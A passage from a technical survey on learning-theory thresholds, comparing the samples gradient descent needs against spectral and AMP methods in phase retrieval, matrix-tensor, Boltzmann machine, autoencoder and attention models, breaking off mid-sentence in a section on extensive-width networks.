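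The thresholds depend on the step sizes and the initial weights as well as the activation. Montanari and Wang chose the step sizes from a grid to get the best accuracy. For a Quad neuron, starting with nearly zero weights lowers the threshold from 3.6 to the 2.1 calculated above, if the conjecture holds.

In both cases α\*(t) rises during training, as the threshold of the normalized loss did in the previous section. At α = 5, for example, the Hessian of a GeLU neuron points towards w\* at the start but no longer does after ten steps. *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow* (Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud, 2026) solves a linear model in which an outlier also disappears, though from the weight matrix instead of the Hessian. The inputs are large in some directions and ten times smaller in others. The network learns the signal quickly through the large directions, and an outlier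 separates from the bulk. The network then fits the noise in the small directions a hundred times more slowly, and for signals of intermediate strength the bulk eventually absorbs the outlier.

Because α\*(t) rises with t, gradient descent could succeed below α\*(∞) at moderate d, as it did with the normalized loss, whose threshold at a random start is only 1.13. The GeLU threshold starts much closer to its final value and reaches 5.85 within ten steps, which probably explains why finite-size runs match the prediction better here. The 1,000-step limit has the opposite effect, because runs that escape slowly just above the threshold count as failures. The agreement is therefore good evidence for the conjecture, but it is not precise enough to confirm the second decimal of 6.05.

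### Wider networks

With five GeLU neurons, the transition drops to about α = 3.5, and it is again nearly the same in every dimension tested. Here the overlap is that of the best neuron. At d = 1,000, the threshold falls as the width increases from 1 to 10, but testing whether it keeps falling at larger widths would have taken too much compute.

The formulas for G may explain the improvement. For a single neuron, G includes the term ℓ″σ′², which is never negative when the loss is convex and so makes downward curvature harder to obtain. In a wide network, this term disappears at leading order. Montanari and Wang do not compare the simulations of five and ten neurons with a computed threshold, because their theory covers either one neuron or many, and five or ten may be too few.

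Width and dimension may also interact. When Montanari and Wang increased the width p and the dimension d together, keeping p/d at 0.01, the transition moved slightly to higher α between d = 400 (4 neurons) and d = 1,200 (12 neurons). The theory covers only the case where p stays fixed as d grows.

### Grokking

In grokking, a network begins to generalize only after it has fitted much of its training data. This can happen here because training has two stages. In the first, which takes a bounded number of steps, the network fits its samples without learning any hard direction, so the training loss falls while the test loss stays high. In the second, after about log d steps, the overlap with the hard directions becomes noticeable and the test loss falls too.

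Montanari and Wang show this for a ReLU neuron at d = 5,000 and α = 17.5, with a step size of 0.5. At first, the overlap stayed near zero and the gap between training and test loss stayed constant. The overlap then rose rapidly, and the neuron generalized almost perfectly. The ReLU has no second derivative at zero, so the theorems do not cover this run, but Quad neurons at α = 10 behaved the same way.

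A series of runs with a GeLU neuron, at the same d and step size, shows how the delay depends on the sample ratio:

| α | Behavior |
|---|---|
| 5 | Overlap near zero throughout |
| 10 | Grokking after about 300 steps |
| 15 | Grokking after about 100 steps |
| 50 | Rapid learning, almost no gap between training and test loss |

A random start at d = 5,000 has an overlap of about 0.014. At a constant growth rate, the overlap would have to grow by about 1.2% per step to reach 0.5 in 300 steps, and by 3.6% to reach it in 100. The growth rate is η|μ|, so these numbers fit an outlier that moves further below zero as α increases. Just above the threshold, the outlier is close to zero, so the delay can be very long. At large α, grokking fades because a neuron with many samples per dimension can hardly lower its training loss without also lowering its test loss.

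## Changing the training to close the gap

On phase retrieval, a GeLU neuron trained from a random start needs about twelve times as many samples as the optimal spectral method. To narrow this gap, a practitioner can change the loss, the starting point, the width of the network, the order in which it learns, and the optimizer. Some of these changes close the gap completely, but they require knowing more about the problem than ordinary training does. Reusing data and raising the learning rate, covered earlier, mainly affect the power of d.

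### A loss that imitates the spectral method

For single-index models, Montanari and Wang point out that gradient steps on a suitable loss can mimic power iteration on the optimal spectral matrix. One way to do this is to give a sample with label y the loss

−½ T(y) (w·x)²,

where T is the preprocessing function from the spectral method. The gradient of the average loss is −Dw, where D is the matrix with weights T(y_i). If we rescale w to length 1 after each step, gradient descent becomes

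w ← (I + ηD)w / ‖(I + ηD)w‖,

which is power iteration. It converges to the leading eigenvector of D in about log d steps, provided that an outlier separates from the bulk. With the optimal T, this happens at every α above α_alg, so for this loss α_GD = α_alg.

This loss rewards a large projection onto inputs with positive weight and penalizes a large projection onto inputs with negative weight, but it doesn't measure how well the student predicts the labels. Its minimum is at the leading eigenvector, whose overlap with w\* is only about 0.48 at α = 1. Getting an accurate estimate therefore requires switching to an ordinary loss afterwards.

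The construction also requires knowing the link function and the noise, because the optimal weight 1 − 1/E[z² | y] depends on both. For example, a small label means a small projection when y = z² but a large one when y = exp(−z²). In the second case, the phase-retrieval weight 1 − 1/y would give the most negative weights to the inputs most aligned with w\*. The student can't estimate E[z² | y] directly from the data because it doesn't observe z. It could try several functions T and look for an outlier, but a poor T raises the threshold.

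### Starting from a spectral estimate

A student with the right T can also compute the leading eigenvector first and then run ordinary gradient descent from it. This starting point already achieves weak recovery at every α above α_alg, so the remaining question is how much, if at all, gradient descent improves the estimate.

Chen and Shen derive exact DMFT equations for this procedure in single-index models. The difficulty is that the starting point depends on the training inputs. They show that a training input's projection onto the spectral estimate behaves like a fresh input's projection multiplied by

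c / (c − T(y)),

where c is a constant larger than every value of T. Inputs with large weights therefore look more aligned with the start than fresh inputs would, and the equations need an additional memory term to account for this. DMFT can describe learning here because a spectral start, unlike a random one, has a visible overlap from the beginning.

The equations hold whenever the spectral estimate has a positive overlap with w\*. However, the theorem assumes a non-negative T, and Mondelli and Montanari showed that no such T works in phase retrieval when α is below about 0.62. The exact description therefore doesn't cover values of α between the threshold at 1/2 and about 0.62.

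Gradient descent has been proved to converge to w\* only at much larger α. Chen and Shen prove it for noiseless labels y = |z| and a squared loss that leaves out very large labels and projections, once α exceeds an unspecified constant. Their proof requires the spectral estimate to be within a distance of 1/5 of w\*, which means an overlap of at least 0.98. By a first-order estimate, reaching that overlap with their preprocessing function min(y, M)² requires α of about 90, even with the best cutoff M. For the squared loss without truncation, nobody has proved convergence with n proportional to d, even from a spectral start.

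Simulations suggest that far fewer samples are enough. With an optimal spectral start, the GeLU neuron of the previous section succeeds at α ≈ 1.2, about a fifth of what it needs from a random start. Success here means a final overlap of at least 1/2, which is stricter than weak recovery and more than the spectral estimate itself reaches at α = 1. This stricter criterion explains part of the remaining gap between α ≈ 1.2 and α = 1/2.

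### Wider networks

Widening the network can make the Hessian at a random start more informative, and it requires no spectral estimate. In *Overparametrization bends the landscape*, Annesi, Bocchi and Cammarota (2025) study a student whose output ŷ is the average of (w_k·x)² over p neurons. The teacher has the same form with p\* neurons, so p\* = 1 is phase retrieval. They use the normalized loss (ŷ − y)²/(a + y) and calculate when the Hessian at a random start has an outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector correlates with the teacher.

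In the Hessian block of neuron k, each sample has a weight proportional to

(ŷ − y + (2/p)(w_k·x)²) / (a + y).

For one neuron, ŷ is the square of a single random projection, which adds noise unrelated to the signal. With many neurons, ŷ averages many such squares and is close to 1, and the last term in the numerator vanishes. Downward curvature then has the weights

(y − 1)/(y + a).

This is the preprocessing function that Mondelli and Montanari proposed for the spectral method, with a in place of √(2α) − 1. If we choose a = √(2α) − 1, the blocks of a very wide student's initial Hessian are therefore the optimal spectral matrix, up to sign and scale. For any fixed a, the threshold in the limit of infinite width is

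α = p\*(a + 1)/2,

which approaches 1/2 for phase retrieval as a tends to 0. (The width goes to infinity after d, so the network always has far fewer neurons than input dimensions.)

The table compares the two extremes for phase retrieval. The one-neuron value for a = 2 comes from solving the outlier condition numerically.

| a | One neuron | Infinite width |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.15 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 1.13 | 1 |
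| 2 | 1.69 | 1.5 |

The gain is largest at small a. The best a also depends on width. For one neuron, the threshold is lowest near a = 1.1, where it is about 1.12, while for an infinitely wide student smaller a is always better.

Width also changes the type of transition. In an ordinary BBP transition, the overlap between the outlier's eigenvector and the signal grows continuously from zero. Annesi and colleagues find that in sufficiently wide networks, this overlap jumps to a positive value at the threshold. In the infinite-width limit of phase retrieval, the outlier condition gives a jump to √(a/(a + 5)), or about 0.41 at a = 1. The overlap jumps when the density of the bulk falls off exponentially fast near its edge, instead of like a square root, leaving very few noise eigenvalues for the outlier to mix with.

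For the same reason, finite-size effects are strong. At a discontinuous transition, the lowest noise eigenvalue at finite d is typically about 1/log d away from the theoretical edge, compared with d^{−2/3} at a continuous one. Ignoring constants, these distances are 0.11 and 0.002 at d = 10,000. The outlier can therefore separate from the noise well below the predicted α. In simulations with a single neuron, the success curves for different d crossed at the predicted α when the transition was continuous, but below it when the transition was discontinuous.

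Adding neurons can slightly raise the threshold near the width at which the transition becomes discontinuous. Annesi and colleagues argue that this rarely matters in practice. They extrapolate the squared overlap down to zero to estimate the α at which the outlier loses all information about the teacher. This lower estimate kept falling with width in the cases they examined, even where the predicted threshold rose.

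Averaging the Hessian over many random starts is related to adding neurons but not equivalent to it. For some problems, averaging produces a known spectral method. For a single neuron, the averaged weights are proportional to (y − 3)/(y + a), because the last term in the numerator no longer vanishes. The outlier condition then gives a threshold of (a + 3)/2, which is 2 at a = 1, worse than the 1.13 for a single random start. Averaging removes the noise in the preprocessing function but can also move that function's dependence on y further from the optimum.

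All of these thresholds concern the Hessian before training, whereas α_GD depends on the Hessian in the states where gradient descent stalls. Annesi and colleagues leave open how width affects those states. The most direct evidence is the drop from about 6 to 3.5 with five GeLU neurons, described in the previous section. Width therefore narrows the gap, but nobody has shown that width closes the gap for gradient descent from a random start.

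### Learning the matrix before the tensor

When the data come from two sources, the order of learning can matter more than the choice of algorithm. Tabanelli, Mergny and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Thresholds in Multi-Modal Learning via the Spiked Matrix-Tensor Model*, study a non-symmetric version of the matrix-tensor model, in which the matrix and the tensor share only one hidden vector:

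Y_ij = u_i v_j/√d + √Δ_m Z_ij,
T_ijk = u_i r_j s_k/d + √Δ_t Z_ijk.

The vectors u, v, r and s have independent Gaussian entries, and Δ_m and Δ_t are the noise variances. The shared vector u might describe a patient's condition, observed through two kinds of imaging. The paper allows the four vectors to have different dimensions, but the formulas are simplest when all four dimensions equal d.

As in the symmetric model, the tensor alone is too noisy for efficient methods when Δ_t is fixed. With the matrix available, AMP with the correct prior recovers u and v when Δ_m < 1, and also recovers r and s when

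Δ_t < 1 − Δ_m.

This is another staircase. The matrix gives an estimate of u with squared overlap 1 − Δ_m. Multiplying the tensor by this estimate along the first index gives a spiked matrix with signal r sᵀ, whose strength is proportional to the overlap. The BBP transition for this new matrix is at Δ_t = 1 − Δ_m.

Ordinary training would minimize the sum of the two squared losses. Since a direct analysis of gradient descent is difficult, Tabanelli and colleagues use maximum-likelihood AMP as a stand-in. They divide the tensor's loss by a factor ρ, where ρ = 1 is the true likelihood. The condition for recovering the matrix becomes

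Δ_m² + Δ_m³/(ρ²Δ_t) < 1.

The second term is the effect of the tensor's noise on the update of u. It grows as Δ_t falls, because the likelihood gives a cleaner tensor more weight. Better tensor data therefore make it harder to learn from the matrix. With ρ = 1, joint learning works for Δ_m up to 0.58 when Δ_t = 0.3, but only up to 0.43 when Δ_t = 0.1.

Increasing ρ reduces the problem. At Δ_t = 0.3, for example, ρ = 3 raises the limit on Δ_m from 0.58 to 0.87. The limit returns to 1 only as ρ tends to infinity, which amounts to fitting the matrix first and the tensor afterwards.

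The sequential method needs only two spectral steps. The student first estimates u and v from the leading singular vectors of the matrix. It then multiplies the tensor by the estimate of u and estimates r and s from the leading singular vectors of the result. Tabanelli and colleagues prove that this method reaches both Bayesian thresholds. At Δ_m = 0.6 and Δ_t = 0.3, joint learning recovers nothing, while the sequential method reaches an overlap of 0.63 with u and v and 0.5 with r and s. Simulations with dimensions of about 1,000, averaged over 500 runs, agreed with the predicted errors. The method's overlaps are lower than those of Bayesian AMP, which also uses the tensor to improve its estimate of u.

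The comparison with joint gradient descent is indirect, but the true disadvantage is probably larger, since gradient flow needs more signal than maximum-likelihood AMP in the symmetric model. Fitting the matrix first helps in that model too, because the matrix alone reveals u once λ exceeds 1. In both models, fitting the easier source first requires knowing in advance which source is easier.

### Spectral updates

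The optimizer Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. It keeps the gradient's singular vectors but makes all the singular values approximately equal. *Spectral Gradient Descent Mitigates Anisotropy-Driven Misalignment* (Braun, Bao and colleagues, 2026) analyzes an idealized version on phase retrieval, without momentum and with exactly equal singular values. The inputs have variance 1 + λ along a direction v, which is perpendicular to w\*, and variance 1 in every direction perpendicular to v. The student network has d neurons with weights W, and its output is xᵀMx, where M = WWᵀ.

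If M starts as a small multiple of the identity, it keeps the form

M = A w\*w\*ᵀ + B vvᵀ + C P,

where P projects onto the remaining directions. Under gradient flow on the population loss, A, B and C at first grow exponentially at rates of 24, 8(1 + λ) and 8. For λ = 10, the uninformative coefficient B grows at a rate of 88. By the time it has increased a thousandfold, A has grown by a factor of only 6.6. The alignment with w\* therefore gets worse before B saturates and A catches up. The high variance also forces gradient descent to take small steps, of order 1/(1 + λ).

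With spectral updates, the square roots of A, B and C all grow by the same amount per step, so v gets no head start. B and C then stop growing at small values while A keeps growing, and the alignment tends to 1.

Spectral updates have a less clear advantage in speed than in stability. With the step sizes in the theorems, they take about √(d + λ) steps to align, while the bound for gradient descent is about λ log d. Ignoring constants, spectral updates have the better bound at d = 10,000 only when λ is above about 11. Braun and colleagues note that spectral updates seemed to tolerate larger steps in their simulations than the theory allows.

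Their simulations also show the effect with mini-batches. With d = 300, 100 neurons and batches of 5,000 samples, gradient descent failed to align at moderately large learning rates when λ was large, while spectral updates still worked. In a second experiment, the input variances followed a power law and w\* lay among the low-variance directions. Gradient descent stayed almost perpendicular to w\*, while spectral updates eventually aligned with it. The loss remained erratic for both.

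The theory uses the population loss, so none of this gives a lower α_GD. It also gives little reason to expect an improvement on ordinary phase retrieval. With equal variances, the signal already grows at a rate of 24 under gradient flow, against 8 for every other direction, and spectral updates remove this advantage. With finite data near the threshold, spectral updates might even do harm, because the signal's eigenvalue is only slightly outside the bulk. Power iteration amplifies that small difference in size, while an update that equalizes the singular values discards it. For a single neuron, the gradient is one column, so a spectral update changes only the length of the step.

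These analyses also don't give sharp thresholds for noisy or mini-batch training. Montanari and Wang's prediction covers full-batch descent, and Braun and colleagues leave the noisy online setting to future work.

| Change | Information required | Effect on the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Loss that imitates power iteration | How the label depends on z, including the noise | Closes the gap to α_alg for single-index models |
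| Spectral start, then gradient descent | The same, for the optimal start | Weak recovery above α_alg, due to the start; proof of convergence to w\* only for large α |
| More neurons | None about the link function, though the results for infinite width use a matching quadratic activation | Initial Hessian informative from α = (a + 1)/2 at infinite width; narrows the gap in simulations of gradient descent |
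| Averaging the Hessian over random starts | None beyond the loss | (a + 3)/2 for one neuron with the normalized loss, so no improvement at a = 1 |
| Less weight on the tensor | Which source is harder | Narrows the gap, and closes it only in the limit of zero weight |
| Matrix first, then tensor | Which source is easier | Restores both Bayesian thresholds |
| Spectral updates | None | No sample threshold known; better alignment when uninformative directions have high variance |

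## Generative models and attention layers with a few hidden directions

In phase retrieval, most of the gap between α_GD and α_alg comes from how the student fits the labels. Generative models learn from unlabeled samples, and attention layers learn from sequences. For small versions of both, theorists have computed the sample ratio at which training finds a fixed number of hidden directions. Some of these models have no gap, but in others the training loss itself creates a gap that no optimizer could close.

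### A Boltzmann machine on spiked data

A restricted Boltzmann machine is a generative network with d visible units, which hold a data point, and k hidden units. The joint probability of a data point v and a hidden state h is proportional to exp(vᵀWh/√d) times a fixed prior for each unit. Training adjusts the d × k weight matrix W to maximize the likelihood, the probability of the observed data. The likelihood is hard to maximize because it depends on the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the units are ±1, this constant is a sum over 2^d visible states, so practitioners have to approximate its gradient by sampling.

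Xu, Krzakala and Zdeborová (2025), in *Learning with Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, prove that the constant becomes simple when d is large and k stays fixed. For a given h, each visible unit receives an input a of size about 1/√d, and the average of exp(±a) over the two signs is close to exp(a²/2). Multiplying over all visible units gives exp(hᵀQh/2), where Q = WᵀW/d is only a k × k matrix. The remaining sum runs over 2^k hidden states, or about a million for 20 hidden units. With a single ±1 hidden unit, the log-likelihood of n samples becomes

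Σ_i log cosh(w·x_i/√d) − n‖w‖²/(2d).

Each sample enters only through its projection onto w, as in a single-index model without labels. This simplification holds for any data set, as long as the weights do not grow too large.

To find a threshold, Xu and colleagues use the spiked covariance model, in the form

x_i = (λ/√d) u_i w\* + z_i,

where w\* has length √d, u_i is a random sign and z_i is standard Gaussian noise. The variance along w\* is 1 + λ², so the BBP condition from the spectral section becomes αλ⁴ > 1.

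AMP has the same threshold. Suppose that its current estimate has a small squared overlap q with w\*. The projection of sample i onto the estimate is then λ√q u_i plus noise of variance 1. AMP next adds up the samples, weighting each by its projection. After division by √n, the sum contains w\* with a coefficient of √α λ²√q, plus noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. The new squared overlap is therefore

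αλ⁴q,

and a small overlap grows exactly when αλ⁴ > 1. At α = 2, this means λ > 0.84. The number of hidden units does not matter, even if it differs from the number of spikes. For dense signals, such as a w\* with random ±1 entries, no estimator achieves weak recovery below this threshold. For very sparse signals, an exhaustive search may do better, as in the spiked matrix.

Xu and colleagues conclude that the trained machine attains the optimal weak-recovery threshold. Their support for this differs between the objective, AMP and gradient descent:

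- **Stationary points.** They prove that every fixed point of their AMP algorithm is a stationary point of the simplified likelihood. If AMP converges, which they assume, state evolution also gives the overlap of these points with the signal. Only for one hidden unit and one spike do they show that the global optimum is among them, under a stability condition that one has to check numerically.
- **AMP.** State evolution is exact for any bounded number of steps from a start that already overlaps with the signal. The threshold comes from linearizing it near zero overlap.
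- **Gradient descent.** They prove DMFT equations for any bounded number of steps, but from a random start the overlap is still negligible after that time. They expect the threshold to carry over and support this with simulations at d = 4,000 and n = 8,000, in which gradient descent from a random start ended with nearly the same overlaps as AMP.

A small calculation suggests why gradient descent does so well here. For small weights, log cosh(a) is close to a²/2, and the log-likelihood is approximately

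(n/2d) wᵀ(S − I)w,

where S is the sample covariance. Gradient descent from very small weights is therefore power iteration with S. At α = 2 and λ = 1, for example, the noise eigenvalues of S end at 2.91 and the outlier is at 3, so the outlier's eigenvector grows fastest.

Phase retrieval requires weighting the samples by their labels, which gradient descent does poorly. A Boltzmann machine with small weights gives every sample the same weight, which is right for spiked data because the information is in the variance of the inputs. The signs u_i are also hidden, so the mean of the samples contains no signal and α must still exceed a positive threshold, but the products x_i x_iᵀ do not depend on the signs.

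This result depends on the choice of objective. Xu and colleagues discuss earlier replica studies of students that in effect maximize Σ x_iᵀWh_i instead of the likelihood. Those studies predicted that such students cannot recover the signal at all.

The machine can also separate two equally strong spikes, because its likelihood has a stationary point at which each hidden unit aligns with one of them, although training may not find this point. Principal component analysis (PCA), which uses the leading eigenvectors of S, finds only the plane that the two spikes span.

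### Structure that PCA cannot see

An autoencoder compresses its input and then reconstructs it. Conde Mendes, Bardone and colleagues (2026), in *A solvable high-dimensional model where nonlinear autoencoders learn structure invisible to PCA*, analyze the smallest one, which has a single neuron and reconstructs x as

x̂ = (w/√d) σ(w·x/√d).

Each data point contains a random amount λ of one hidden direction u\* and a random amount ν of another, v\*. A rescaling then makes the variance along v\* equal to that of the noise. The amounts λ and ν are uncorrelated but dependent. In the main example, λ is a standard Gaussian, and ν is √2 if |λ| exceeds 0.674 and −√2 otherwise. The covariance of the data then has a spike along u\* and does not depend on v\*.

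Once α > 1 in this example, AMP finds both u\* and v\*, while PCA finds only u\*, however large α is. After partly learning u\*, AMP can estimate λ for each sample, and λ² carries information about ν. This is a staircase whose two steps occur at the same α. More generally, AMP finds v\* in this way if the average of λ^k ν is non-zero for some k. The smallest such k is the correlation exponent, which is 2 in the example.

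Whether an autoencoder finds v\* depends on its activation. When w has length √d and its overlaps m_u and m_v are small, gradient flow on the population loss gives approximately

dm_u/dt = A m_u,
dm_v/dt = B m_u² + C m_u³.

If A is positive, m_u grows exponentially, and m_v grows with it if B or C is non-zero. The constants A, B and C are proportional to the second, third and fourth Hermite coefficients of σ(z)² − 2zσ(z). B also contains the average of λ²ν, and C the average of λ³ν. For tanh, this function is even, so B is zero and the network misses v\* in the example. For the ReLU, the function is −max(z, 0)², whose fourth coefficient is zero, so the network can use a dependence through λ² but not one through λ³.

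| Activation | Finds u\* | Finds v\*, correlation exponent 2 | Finds v\*, correlation exponent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | Yes | No | No |
| z² | No | No | No |
| ReLU | Yes | Yes | Not always |
| tanh | Yes | Not always | Yes |
| ELU, Swish, sigmoid, GELU | Yes | Yes | Yes |

These results concern growth within a time of order log d, and the successes hold for weights of length √d. With finite data, Conde Mendes and colleagues trained autoencoders on the example at d = 2,000 using full-batch Adam, a common variant of gradient descent. ReLU and ELU networks found both directions, while a linear network and one with the activation tanh(z/4) found only u\*. The overlaps agreed with a replica calculation for the global minimum of the loss. However, every nonlinear network they considered needed a larger α than PCA needs to find u\*, and therefore a larger α than AMP needs to find both directions.

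Test loss is a poor guide to what these networks have learned. The reconstruction x̂ is always a multiple of w, and the best multiple is the projection of x onto w, which is what a linear autoencoder computes. A nonlinear autoencoder therefore can't have a lower reconstruction error than a linear one with the same direction. In the simulations, the linear network had the lowest test loss, so selecting a network by validation loss would favor it. But when Conde Mendes and colleagues used the learned weights to predict the sign of x·v\*, the linear network did no better than chance, while the networks that had found v\* did much better. Among those, the ReLU network had a higher test loss than the ELU network but classified better at large α.

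### Attention heads and the informative token

An attention layer computes weighted averages of a sequence's tokens, which are vectors that may represent words. *How Does Attention Help?* (Seddik, 2026) shows that the weights alone can shift a threshold, using weights that are fixed rather than trained. Each token contains a hidden direction with a random sign, and the signs at different positions are correlated. The student takes the weighted average of each sequence's tokens and computes the leading eigenvector of the covariance of these averages. The best weights are the leading eigenvector of the signs' correlation matrix. For example, if the first 5 of 20 positions share a sign and the other signs are independent, the best weights give a signal-to-noise ratio 2.5 times that of equal weights. With a large vocabulary, the BBP condition then requires about six times fewer sequences.

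Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová (2026), in *Attention Head Specialization*, study trained weights. Each sequence has L tokens of dimension d. All are Gaussian noise, except that one token, at a random position, also contains

(θ₁k₁\* + … + θ_F k_F\*)/√d.

All sequences share the hidden feature vectors k_f\*, while the strengths θ_f are drawn anew for each sequence from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance ν_f. The label y is the informative token itself, so the task is to identify that token.

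The student has H attention heads. Head h computes the score k_h·X_ℓ/√d for each token X_ℓ, turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1 with the softmax function, and averages the tokens with these weights. The output f(X) is the mean over heads. Training minimizes

Σ_i ‖y_i − f(X_i)‖²/(2d) + (r/2) Σ_h ‖k_h‖²,

where r is the strength of a penalty on large weights. A single head aligned with a feature gives the informative token a high weight when θ_f is positive and a low weight when it is negative. Two heads with opposite weights cover both cases. Learning a feature therefore requires the heads to specialize.

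Catteau and colleagues compute the global minimum of this loss with the replica method. At small α, no head overlaps with any feature, and the test error rises with α because the heads fit noise. At a first threshold, two heads specialize on the strongest feature. At later thresholds, more pairs specialize on weaker features, and the test error has a kink at each of these thresholds. This order is a property of the global minimum, so it does not depend on the path training takes.

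Simulations agree closely with these predictions. With variances of 5 and 4, five tokens, four heads and r = 0.2, networks trained at d = 4,000 learned the two features one after the other, near the predicted thresholds. Training started from random weights perpendicular to the features and used L-BFGS, which estimates the curvature of the loss from successive full-batch gradients.

In a second version of the task, one feature always has the same sign and the other flips. The student learns the constant feature at any α > 0, and only the flipping one requires specialization. Simulations at d = 2,000 again matched the theory. When the penalty is weak, there is an additional phase in which neither head has found the flipping feature and the two differ only in how they fit the noise, which Catteau and colleagues confirmed at d = 6,000. Different attention patterns therefore don't prove that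 heads have specialized in anything useful. The replica calculation assumes a simple structure for the minima, which nobody has proved for this non-convex loss and which is least certain when the penalty is weak.

To look for similar behavior in a language model, Catteau and colleagues trained small versions of BERT, which learns to fill in masked words. Each network had four layers of eight heads and trained on a fixed set of between 1,000 and 60,000 sequences. They measured how often the best head attended most to a word's grammatical parent. This score rose sharply over a limited range of data set sizes, and the validation loss changed abruptly in the same range. But the four most common grammatical relations all emerged at about the same data set size, so these data show no sequence of thresholds. The experiment also used only one model size, which is not enough to establish that the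 sharp rise is a phase transition.

### Objective gaps and optimizer gaps

The attention model has a large gap even though training works as well as it can. The optimal student can infer the features from the labels alone, because each label is the informative token. The labels follow a spiked covariance model with variance 1 + ν_f along feature f, so the Bayes-optimal threshold is

α = 1/ν_f².

For variances of 5 and 4, this gives thresholds of 0.04 and 0.0625. PCA on the labels reaches these thresholds, so they are also algorithmic thresholds. Catteau and colleagues find that the attention layer's thresholds are higher.

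How much higher depends partly on the penalty. When r is large, the threshold for the first feature is r/C, where C measures how strongly the population loss curves downwards along that feature at zero weights. Expanding the softmax to second order gives

C = ν(1 − 1/L)(1 − 2/L)/(HL).

Catteau and colleagues simulated one feature with ν = 8, five tokens, two heads and r = 3 at d = 5,000, and found a transition close to r/C. Here C = 0.384, so the threshold is about 7.8, and the attention layer needs about 500 times as many sequences as the Bayes-optimal threshold of 1/64, or 0.016. C also determines how quickly the layer specializes in one-pass training without a penalty, which takes a time of about log(√d/η)/C for small initial weights of size η. A sudden drop in the loss during training can therefore have the same cause as a threshold in the number of samples.

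We can split the gap between α_alg and α_GD at the sample ratio where the global minimum of the training loss first overlaps with the hidden direction. The part below this ratio is an objective gap, because even a perfect optimizer would fail there, and the part above it is an optimizer gap, because the minimum overlaps with the hidden direction but training does not reach it.

| Model | Best efficient method | Global minimum of the loss | Training from a random start |
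|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine, one unit and one spike | αλ⁴ = 1 | αλ⁴ = 1 | αλ⁴ = 1 expected |
| Autoencoder, hidden direction in the main example | α = 1 | Above 1 | Agrees with the global minimum |
| Attention, ν = 8 and r = 3 | α = 0.016 | About 7.8 | About 7.8 |
| Phase retrieval, normalized loss with a = 1 | α = 1/2 | At most 1 | About 6 to 7 |

In phase retrieval, the gap comes mainly from the optimizer. Above α = 1, the noiseless labels determine w\* up to sign, so the global minimum gives perfect recovery, but gradient descent needs a much larger α to succeed. In the attention and autoencoder models, training reaches the predicted global minimum, so their gaps come from the objective.

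A spectral start helps with an optimizer gap, as it did for the GeLU neuron in the previous section. It does not help with an objective gap, because training towards the global minimum removes the student's initial overlap. Closing an objective gap requires a different loss, penalty or architecture. In the attention model, reducing the penalty strength r can lower the threshold, but if the penalty is very weak, the heads fit noise and specialize later.

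Starting a second run at the hidden directions can show whether the optimizer or the objective prevents recovery. If the run keeps its overlap and ends with a lower loss than runs from a random start, the optimizer is the cause. If the overlap disappears, the cause is the objective. The BERT experiment cannot separate these causes. Catteau and colleagues stopped each run at its lowest validation loss, so the networks were not at minima of their training loss. The data set size at which grammatical heads emerged also depended on the learning rate.

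### Thresholds for deeper attention

For networks with several attention layers, the algorithmic thresholds are available from a generalization of the stability formula. Troiani, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks*, study labels of the form

y = g(Wx/√d),

where the columns of x are M tokens and the rows of W are a fixed number of hidden directions. Every token is projected onto the same directions. Stacked attention layers with low-rank weights fit this form, because each layer only mixes the tokens, in proportions that depend on their projections.

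With one hidden direction and a label that does not change when its sign flips, let z_a be the projection of token a. The threshold is then

1/α_alg = Σ_{a,b} E[(E[z_a z_b − δ_ab | y])²],

where δ_ab is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise. For a single token, this is the earlier stability formula. With more tokens, every pair contributes, because all tokens of a sequence give information about the same direction. With several directions, the threshold depends in the same way on the largest growth factor of a linear map on matrices.

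For two tokens and two layers with one direction each, Troiani and colleagues report that AMP learns the second layer above α ≈ 0.14 and the first above α ≈ 0.79, which is again a staircase. (The value 0.14 is probably slightly too low, because with two tokens the sum in the formula is at most 6, which implies a threshold of at least 1/6.) AMP ended with the same overlaps when it started close to the true weights, which suggests that there is no hard phase. With three layers, AMP learned the last layer first and then the other two together.

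In simulations at d = 500 that used each batch for three consecutive steps, SGD learned the two layers in the same order. The order was reversed in a transformer that Troiani and colleagues trained to classify real questions, so it depends on the task or the architecture. The SGD simulations used α = 15, about 19 times the higher AMP threshold. This is too large for the simulations to show how far SGD's thresholds lie above AMP's, or whether the squared loss or the optimizer would cause the difference.

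## Weight matrices whose rank grows with the dimension

The models so far have a fixed number of hidden directions, but real layers are often about as wide as their inputs. A hidden matrix with rank proportional to d has on the order of d² unknowns, so the natural sample ratio is α₂ = n/d².

The simplest example is a wide version of phase retrieval. The teacher has m\* = κ\*d neurons with standard Gaussian weights w_j\*, and the label is the average of their squared projections:

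y = xᵀM\*x/d, with M\* = (1/m\*) Σ_j w_j\* w_j\*ᵀ.

From here on, κ is a width divided by d. Rotating the neurons among themselves leaves M\* unchanged, so the student can recover only M\*, not the individual neurons. Without data, the best guess for M\* is its mean, the identity matrix. If we scale the squared error so that this guess has an error of 1 and perfect recovery has an error of 0, weak recovery means an error that stays below 1.

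### Some overlap at every positive α₂

On this scale, the weak-recovery threshold is zero because the label is linear in M\*. Since M\* has about d²/2 independent entries, n labels give n linear equations for M\* − I. The smallest-norm solution is the projection of M\* − I onto the span of n random matrices, and it keeps a fraction 2α₂ of the squared length. Linear regression on the entries of M\* therefore has error 1 − 2α₂, which is below 1 for any α₂ > 0. In ordinary phase retrieval, the same fraction is 2α/d, which vanishes as d grows, so the student has to exploit the low rank. This is why phase retrieval has a positive threshold.

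Maillard, Troiani and colleagues (2024), in *Bayes-optimal learning of an extensive-width neural network from quadratically many samples*, show how the threshold returns as κ\* tends to 0. Let a = n/(dm\*) be the number of samples per weight. In this limit, the optimal error without label noise is 1 up to a = 1/2 and

4a(1 − a)

from there to a = 1, where it reaches zero. For a single neuron, a is the usual α, and 1/2 is the threshold of phase retrieval. At a small positive κ\*, the curve is a smoothed version of this one. For example, at κ\* = 0.01 and a = 0.4, linear regression already has an error of 0.992.

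Since the error falls smoothly from 1, the only sharp threshold is where it reaches zero, so most work on this regime concerns perfect recovery.

### The Bayes-optimal error

Maillard and colleagues reduce the problem to removing noise from a matrix. Let G be a symmetric Gaussian matrix with eigenvalues between −2 and 2, and let ρ_t be the density of the eigenvalues of M\* + √t G. Without label noise, the optimal error E follows from

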